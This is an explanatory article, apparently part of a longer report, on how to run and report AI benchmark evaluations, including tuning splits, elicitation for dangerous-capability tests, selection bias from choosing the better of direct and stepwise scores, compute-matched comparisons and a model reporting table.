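With 200 items, this could mean 4 for exploring, 147 for tuning and 49 for the final score. A score near 50% on 49 items has a 95% interval of about ±14 points, which may be too wide to detect the effect of written steps. In the earlier example, steps raised a score on 200 items by 10 ± 7.5 points. With the same rates of gain and loss on 49 items, the result would be 10 ± 15 points, so the evaluator could not tell whether the steps had helped.

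The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. It notes that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets is usually what matters, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark can tune on a smaller share of it. The type of tuning should matter too, because choosing between a direct prompt and two or three stepwise ones takes far fewer items than training the model further.

The Network also suggests comparing results on the exploratory set with published scores to check that the provider is not running a degraded version of the model. Because the set has 2 to 5 items, this would reveal only a severe fault. An evaluator who suspects a smaller fault could make the same comparison on the tuning set.

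### Failures that remain after tuning

When a model still fails some of the final items, the evaluator has to decide whether to count every failure against it. For agent tasks, one approach is to consider how easily someone could fix each failure.

Some failures have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the agent may refuse, use the wrong answer format, or submit its work unchecked with most of its token budget left. An evaluator who wants to know what a capable user could obtain can fix the problem and run the task again, because such a user would do the same. Other failures have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a technical idea, or be unable to use information from earlier in a long task. The evaluator should try to reduce these failures during tuning and count any that remain.

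The choice is harder when a fix would help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task. Telling it to check less would solve that problem but could let errors through on other tasks. The evaluator can look for the best compromise on the tuning set and accept the remaining failures, or correct those failures individually and report the corrections.

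Sorting failures in this way depends on judgement, so a second person should read the failed runs and check the decisions. The method is also poorly suited to claims about typical use, because customers don't have an evaluator to repair their failed runs. A score that includes such repairs would overstate the results they can expect.

### Matching the effort to the user

How hard an evaluator should try to elicit a capability depends on the people considered in the risk assessment. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires elicitation to at least match what the relevant misusers could do, and to match the model's expected use, for example by giving the model equivalent tools. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power, each of which affects the protocol.

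Whether it is realistic for a test to supply the steps depends on how well the assumed user knows the subject. Anyone can ask a model to think step by step, but only someone who understands the problem can write a correct list of sub-questions. An expert may therefore be able to use a latent capability that a novice cannot. If an expert publishes the list, though, novices can copy it, which is a reason to test with somewhat more help than the assumed user has today.

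Subject knowledge also affects how evaluators should count attempts. A common measure, pass@k, treats an item as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 12 succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. This is a fair estimate for someone who can recognise success, such as a hacker who can tell whether an attempt got them into a system. A novice with 12 laboratory plans may not know which one would work, so 10% is closer to what that person could achieve.

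How much else evaluators include in a test depends on their technical skill and money. A person with an ordinary account can raise the model's reasoning effort and try several prompts. A skilled programmer can build a scaffold, and a well-funded group might train an open model further.

The documents developers publish make it hard to check whether they have matched their elicitation to likely users. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18% overall and 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. Phrases such as "as appropriate" often made it difficult to predict what a company would do. However, these scores combine many criteria, and a vague policy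 does not prove that a company's tests are weak.

More direct evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what eight developers reported about their elicitation methods:

| Developer and model | Examples of reported elicitation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Extended thinking, tools, prompts revised after studying failures, and "helpful-only" versions of the model |
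| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Up to 12 attempts at capture-the-flag challenges, tools, and custom training |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agent software with chain of thought and reflection, and 10 to 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None mentioned |

OpenAI did not specify which of its evaluations used the custom training. The five developers in the last row may have used elicitation without reporting it, and all eight may have changed their practices since these models came out. Even a detailed list of methods does not show that the effort was sufficient. To justify 12 attempts, for example, a company would have to explain what kind of user it had in mind and why that user would stop at 12.

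### One protocol for all models or the best for each

Evaluators disagree about whether to compare models under one fixed protocol or under the best protocol for each. The case for a fixed protocol is that nobody can attribute a difference in scores to one model having had a better prompt. A fixed protocol is also cheaper and easier for others to repeat. If evaluators tune the protocol for each model, the ranking may reflect how much work they put into each one, and a company that knows its own model well has an advantage.

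The case against a fixed protocol is that the same prompt and settings can suit one model much better than another. The Network points out that testing a model with a prompt that works badly for it reveals little about what it could do with a suitable one. The AI Security Institute likewise finds that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

When evaluators fix a setting across models, their choice can also change the result. In Sun and colleagues' tests on the 2026 AIME, Claude Sonnet 5 was far ahead of GPT-5.6-terra with reasoning effort at "none", but almost level with it at the highest settings. Some protocols, such as turning thinking off, are not available for every model.

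One compromise is to standardise the search for a protocol. The evaluator draws up a list of prompts and settings, tries every combination on each model using the tuning items, and picks the best one for that model. The final comparison then uses new items and the same scoring rule for all models. This gives every model the same opportunity, although the list may still favour the models its author knows best. The search also takes more compute. Five prompts at four effort levels make 20 combinations, so 147 tuning items would require 2,940 replies per model, even with one attempt at each.

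The purpose of the evaluation often determines which test to run. A business that wants to swap the model in its existing software without rewriting the prompts should compare candidates using those prompts, while one that plans to build new software around the model it chooses should compare each candidate's best performance.

A fixed protocol can hide an increase in risk during a safety assessment. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a company may skip independent external evaluation of a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already accepted as safe. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. If the company used a prompt written for the older model, the new one might score no higher only because the prompt suited it badly.

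### A decision for a laboratory-planning benchmark

Suppose a company has a benchmark of 200 laboratory-planning problems. Each problem describes a goal, the available equipment and some constraints, and the task is to write a plan. Graders use a guide written by specialists to decide whether the plan would work. Under the company's policy, a model needs stronger safeguards if a person with basic laboratory training could use it to get a workable plan more than half the time.

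The claim is therefore about what a particular kind of user could obtain. This user can choose the highest reasoning effort and copy a general prompt from the internet, but could not write a correct list of sub-questions for each problem. The main test should have the model generate its own steps and give it the tools that come with an ordinary account. A direct test could miss the ability, and a test with supplied steps would measure what a more experienced scientist could obtain.

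A refusal shows that a safeguard worked, but the model may still be able to write the requested plan. The evaluator therefore measures ability on a version with as few safeguards as possible and tests the released version separately. When the model attempts a problem several times, the evaluator averages the scores instead of counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, because the user probably can't tell which of several plans would work.

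Only a few prompts are worth comparing, so the evaluator uses 4 problems for exploring and 56 for tuning, and keeps 140 for the final score. Imagine that all three protocols were then run on those 140 problems, with these results:

| Protocol | Workable plans |
|---|---|
| Direct test | 38% |
| Self-generated steps | 62% |
| Steps supplied by a specialist | 81% |

The 95% interval around the middle score extends at most 8 points either way, so the score is clearly above the company's 50% limit and the model needs stronger safeguards. If the company had run only the direct test, it would have concluded that the existing safeguards were enough.

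The 81% score is relevant to a different scenario, in which a specialist misuses the model. But a specialist who can write the steps might also be able to write the plan, so the score does not measure how much the model adds. An uplift study would test that better, because it compares what people can do with the model and with existing resources, such as an internet search. Guidance on such studies is still at an early stage. NIST opened a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February.

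## What can go wrong when both scores are reported together?

When a model has two scores on the same benchmark, anyone who quotes its result has to choose one or compare them. Either approach can mislead readers, even when both scores are accurate.

### One model's steps against another's direct answer

Google's *Gemini* report of December 2023 contains MMLU scores for Google's largest model at the time, Gemini Ultra, and for OpenAI's GPT-4 under several protocols (in percent):

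| Protocol | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, with five examples in the prompt | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Direct, most probable answer | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| 32 chains of thought | 85.0 | about 87.3 |
| 32 chains of thought, or the direct answer if they disagree | 90.0 | 87.3 |

In the last protocol, the majority answer counts only if enough of the 32 chains of thought agree on it. Google tuned the required level of agreement for each model on separate validation questions.

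GPT-4 was ahead in the first three rows, by 0.2 to 2.7 points, and Gemini Ultra was ahead in the last, also by 2.7. Google's public page for Gemini compared Gemini Ultra's score from the last row, 90.0%, with GPT-4's from the first, 86.4%. Google noted in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed, but readers could not tell from it that GPT-4 had led under three of the four protocols. On the same page, Google called Gemini the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. Google gave the experts' accuracy as 89.8%, and Gemini Ultra scored 5 to 6 points below that under the first three protocols.

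The same figures show that a small average gain can hide larger changes in both directions. Chains of thought alone raised Gemini Ultra's accuracy by just 1 point over its most probable direct answer. The combined protocol scored 6 points higher than direct answering, and the two differ only on questions where the chains agreed. It scored 5 points higher than the chains alone, and those two differ only where the chains disagreed. Writing out steps must therefore have corrected at least 6% of the answers and turned at least 5% from right to wrong.

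In 2025, a similar dispute arose over how to combine attempts. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives Grok 3 a score of 93.3% on that year's AIME, using the most common of 64 answers to each problem. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, Grok 3 scored 77.3% with one attempt per problem, and the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 82%. OpenAI's o3-mini, with a reported score of 86.6% at high effort, ranked below both models when they had 64 attempts but above both when they had one. All of these scores come from stepwise tests, so labelling them "with reasoning" would not have shown how many attempts each model had.

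Readers can also mix protocols when they compare scores from different companies' tables. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examined the tables that four companies published with new models within about a week of one another, and found that the companies had copied many competitors' scores from other companies' announcements or public leaderboards. On AutomationBench, a test of agents, Anthropic's table gave Claude Opus 5 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6%, while Meta's gave them 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 leads in both tables, but a reader who took its score from Anthropic's table and GPT-5.6 Sol's from Meta's would put it almost 20 points behind.

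Marie accepts reusing a published score if the protocol is the same, but a company may search for the best settings for its new model while quoting older or lower-effort results for its rivals. One model's scores in different modes can also differ by more than the scores of competing models. According to *Life After Llama*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis measured Meta's Muse Spark at 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam in its thinking mode, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (44.7%) and GPT-5.4 (41.6%). Meta reported 58% for the same model in a mode it calls contemplating.

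### Choosing the higher score

Reporting only the better of two scores overstates the result, just as keeping the best of ten prompts does. Suppose a direct and a stepwise protocol are equally good, with a true accuracy of 60% each, and the evaluator runs both on 200 items. Call the two scores A and B. The higher one equals their average plus half the distance between them:

max(A, B) = (A + B) ÷ 2 + |A − B| ÷ 2

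The first term is 60% on average, so the second term is the bias. Each score has a standard error of σ = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or 3.46 points. If the errors in the two scores have correlation ρ, the difference A − B has a standard deviation of σ√[2(1 − ρ)]. The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2 ÷ π) times its standard deviation, and half of that gives:

bias = σ × √[(1 − ρ) ÷ π]

With independent errors, the bias is 3.46 × 0.564, or about 2 points. Tests on the same items usually have correlated errors, which reduces the bias to 1.4 points if ρ is 0.5 and to 0.9 if ρ is 0.8. The evaluator can also calculate the bias as √[D ÷ (2πn)], where D is the share of the n items on which the two results differ. If 60 of the 200 items differ, the bias is 1.5 points. When one protocol is much better than the other, the evaluator will choose it regardless of random error, and the bias almost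 disappears.

Held-out items remove the bias because luck on the items used for choosing does not carry over to new ones. If the evaluator uses 100 items to choose and reports the score on the other 100, the expected score is the true 60%. But halving the number of items raises the standard error from 3.5 to 4.9 points, so a single held-out score will typically be further from the truth than the inflated one. Held-out scores are as likely to be too low as too high, so their errors average out over many evaluations, while the inflation does not.

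*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found the same trade-off in automated systems that revise themselves repeatedly and keep the versions that score well. Scoring the final version on held-out items brought the average bias to within 0.3 points of zero, but the typical error was 11 to 12 points with 16 held-out items and still 4 to 5 points with 128.

The bias grows with the number of candidates, and public leaderboards can have more than a hundred. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied a leaderboard of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. They estimate that the top score of 79.2%, shared by two models, was 0.9 points too high. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. To test their correction for this bias, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's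 tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

An evaluator with few items can make better use of them by splitting them many times, choosing a protocol on one part and scoring it on the other each time, then averaging the results. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this for prompts found by automatic search. Its method weights every candidate instead of picking one, which makes the uncertainty easier to calculate but changes what the score means. With the setting used in the paper's main experiments, two protocols that scored 70% and 60% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The final score would be close to the average for the two protocols rather than an estimate of how well the better one works.

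### Unequal resources

Part of the advantage of a stepwise reply may come from the extra computation it uses. As Sprague and colleagues point out, a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by combining several direct answers.

To do this, the evaluator has to decide what to count. Suppose the prompt takes 500 tokens, a direct answer 20 and a stepwise reply 600. Counting only output, one stepwise reply uses as many tokens as 30 direct answers. But companies also charge for reading the prompt. If an output token costs five times as much as a prompt token, a direct answer costs as much as 600 prompt tokens, including the prompt itself, and a stepwise reply as much as 3,500, so one stepwise reply costs slightly less than six direct answers.

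Suppose the benchmark consists of 200 yes-no questions, and the evaluator takes a majority vote of five direct answers to each. The model answers 125 of the questions correctly in 90% of direct attempts and the other 75 in only 10%, so a single attempt scores 60% on average. The majority vote is right more than 99% of the time on the 125 questions and less than 1% of the time on the 75, so it scores about 62.5%. If the stepwise score is 70%, the advantage of writing out steps shrinks from 10 points to about 7.5. Taking thirty direct answers instead of five would barely change the score, because the majority would still be wrong on the 75 questions.

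Voting can help more on open-ended questions, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. A correct answer that the model gives in only 30% of attempts can still win if no wrong answer is as common.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) made this kind of comparison with small reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1. With about the same number of tokens, attempts that skipped the thinking stage beat attempts that used it, and the gap widened as the number of attempts grew. Replies without the thinking stage could still include reasoning steps, so the study compares shorter with longer reasoning rather than strictly direct with stepwise answers.

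The study's scores also depended on the rule for combining attempts. On the 2024 AIME, with thinking limited to 3,500 tokens, at least one attempt was right on 73.3% of the problems, but a majority vote was right on 43.3%. The token limit may have put thinking at a disadvantage, since Qwen3-8B used about 11,400 tokens per problem on the same competition when Wang, Yang and colleagues did not limit its thinking.

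Two protocols with the same token limit can use very different numbers of tokens, and the limit can cut off one protocol's replies far more often than the other's. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the full GSM8K test set, with and without thinking, under several limits. At 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% without thinking and 18.0% with it, because 98.6% of the thinking replies ran into the limit. The few that finished were all correct. The two modes reached the same accuracy only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where thinking used an average of 744 tokens and non-thinking 153. The scores at 256 tokens therefore made thinking look far worse than it was, and the scores at 2,048 didn't show that it used almost five times as many tokens for the same accuracy. An evaluator can avoid both mistakes by reporting how many tokens each protocol used and what share of its replies were cut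 off.

### Scores in different units

In agent evaluations, the two published numbers are often an end-to-end score and the share of subtasks solved. Both are percentages, so readers may subtract one from the other. In Cybench, for example, o1-preview completed 10.0% of the challenges and solved 46.8% of the subtasks, but the 36.8-point difference does not measure anything.

Suppose every task in an evaluation has five subtasks, and an agent solves the first four but always fails the last. Its subtask score is 80% and its end-to-end score is 0%. If the evaluator divides the last subtask of each task into four smaller ones, and the agent fails those too, its subtask score drops to 50%. The difference between the two scores has fallen by 30 points, although the agent's behaviour has not changed. More data would not settle which difference is correct, because the evaluator chooses how large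 a subtask is.

Subtracting one score from the other makes sense when both count the same thing over the same items. For example, an evaluator can subtract the share of challenges solved without guidance from the share solved with it, provided the agent had the same budget in both modes. Partial credit is still worth publishing in a separate column. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests agents on audit documents, lists strict pass rates and partial credit separately for GPT-6 Astra at each of five effort levels, along with average running time and cost.

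### Unreadable answers

A stepwise reply gives the scoring program more text to search, so the program can fail to find the answer more often than in a direct reply. Suppose a model has the same ability under both protocols and is right on 70% of the items where the program finds an answer. If the program finds no answer in 2% of the direct replies and 12% of the stepwise replies, and counts those replies as wrong, the model scores 68.6% directly and 61.6% with steps. The steps would seem to lower the score by 7 points, but the whole difference comes from the program's failure to find answers.

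*Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes this fault in its own test of how sensitive benchmarks are to changes in format. The changes affected whether the program could read the answers, so the shifts in score reflected how many answers it could read, not how the model behaved. The paper proposes that at least 95% of answers should be readable. That minimum is reasonable, but if the program can read all of the direct answers and only 95% of the stepwise ones, up to 5 points of the gap may still come from scoring.

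Leaving out the missing answers can introduce a different bias. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, reports that the model GLM-4.7 answered only 93 to 95% of the questions in a repeated test, because requests with long clinical prompts timed out. The questions it answered may have been easier than the full set.

Sprague and colleagues adjusted their scoring program to each model and dataset until few answers were unreadable. An evaluator who does this should finish before seeing which answers are right and take equal care with both protocols.

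### Mistaking the two scores for capability and reliability

Readers may mistake the higher score for what the model can do and the lower one for what it can be trusted to do. The higher score may overstate capability, because it can include luck or a plan that the evaluator supplied, or understate it, because an untried protocol may do better. The lower score is weak evidence of reliability, which is whether a model gives the same quality of answer each time under the same conditions.

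Two models can both average 70% on a direct test even if one gets the same 70% of the items right every time and the other has a 70% chance on every item. Over five attempts, the first answers 70% of the items correctly every time, and the second only about 17% (0.7 to the power of 5). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, points out that users can work around an agent's failures if it always fails the same tasks, but not if it fails different tasks each time. It also reports that reliability improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025.

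Even a score based on repeated attempts depends on how much consistency the evaluator requires. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put each GPQA Diamond question to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times per prompt. Most results were barely better than guessing when a question counted as solved only if all 100 answers were right, but the models did much better when 51 right answers were enough. Neither figure is the model's true reliability, because the right standard depends on how the model is used. A user who acts on a single answer needs a stricter standard than one who asks several times and takes the majority answer.

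### Two scores or one?

The main argument for publishing both scores is that readers have different uses for them. A company whose product has to reply at once needs the direct score, and one that can wait for reasoning needs the stepwise score. Publishing both also removes the selection bias, since the evaluator no longer discards the lower number. It lets other researchers compare their results under either protocol, and a large gap shows them that the choice of protocol matters. If Google's public page had included both pairs of MMLU scores, readers could have seen that the ranking changed with the protocol.

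The case for a single headline score is that many decisions need one. A company that requires stronger safeguards above 50% cannot act on scores of 38% and 62% unless it has already decided which one counts. Two prominent scores also let each side of an argument quote the one it prefers, and people who copy a score rarely include the footnote explaining the difference.

The purpose of the evaluation can help decide between them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes between checking that a change has not broken a model, ranking models, and assessing what a model can do. A developer checking for damage mainly needs one score from an unchanged protocol, because the trend matters more than the level. Ranking models requires a common protocol or a common method of choosing one. Reporting both scores matters most when assessing capability, because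 the difference between them is part of the evidence.

For most published evaluations, it is best to name the headline protocol before the run, based on the claim the score will support, and to publish the other score beside it with enough detail to interpret both. The evaluator then cannot choose the more flattering result afterwards, and readers with a different purpose still get the number they need.

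### A model reporting table

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, checks whether each paper discloses the reasoning mode, thinking effort, tools, scaffold, use of several agents, and prompting strategy. A paper can disclose all of these and still have used a poor prompt, as the audit acknowledges. Publishing the exact prompts and the model's replies would let readers judge whether the prompts were good.

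The table below adds the costs and the item-level results. It uses the invented 200-item evaluation from earlier, which gave 60% for the direct test and 70% for self-generated steps, and it also includes the vote of five direct answers. The accuracy intervals are for accuracy on similar new items, the broader of the two quantities that NIST distinguishes. If the steps were supplied, the row for help should list who wrote them and whether they contain any answers. For an agent task, the table would also need the scaffold, the step limit and separate rows for whole tasks and subtasks.

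| | Direct, one attempt | Direct, vote of five | Self-generated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in the report | Comparison | Check at similar cost | Headline, named before the run |
| Instruction | Final answer only | Final answer only | Think step by step |
| Reasoning mode | Off | Off | Off |
| Help and tools | None | None | None |
| Attempts per item | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Average output tokens per item | 20 | 100 | 600 |
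| Cost per item, relative to one direct attempt | 1 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Replies cut off by the token limit | 0 of 200 | 0 of 1,000 | 3 of 200 |
| Unreadable answers, counted as wrong | 2 of 200 | 9 of 1,000 | 5 of 200 |
| Correct items | 120 (60%) | 125 (62.5%) | 140 (70%) |
| 95% interval for accuracy | 53 to 67% | 56 to 69% | 64 to 76% |
| Items that changed in a repeat run | 40 | Not repeated | 32 |
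| Items gained and lost against one direct attempt | – | 13 gained, 8 lost | 40 gained, 20 lost |
| Difference from one direct attempt (95% interval) | – | 2.5 points (−2.0 to 7.0) | 10 points (2.5 to 17.5) |
| Items gained and lost against the vote | – | – | 35 gained, 20 lost |
| Difference from the vote (95% interval) | – | – | 7.5 points (0.3 to 14.7) |
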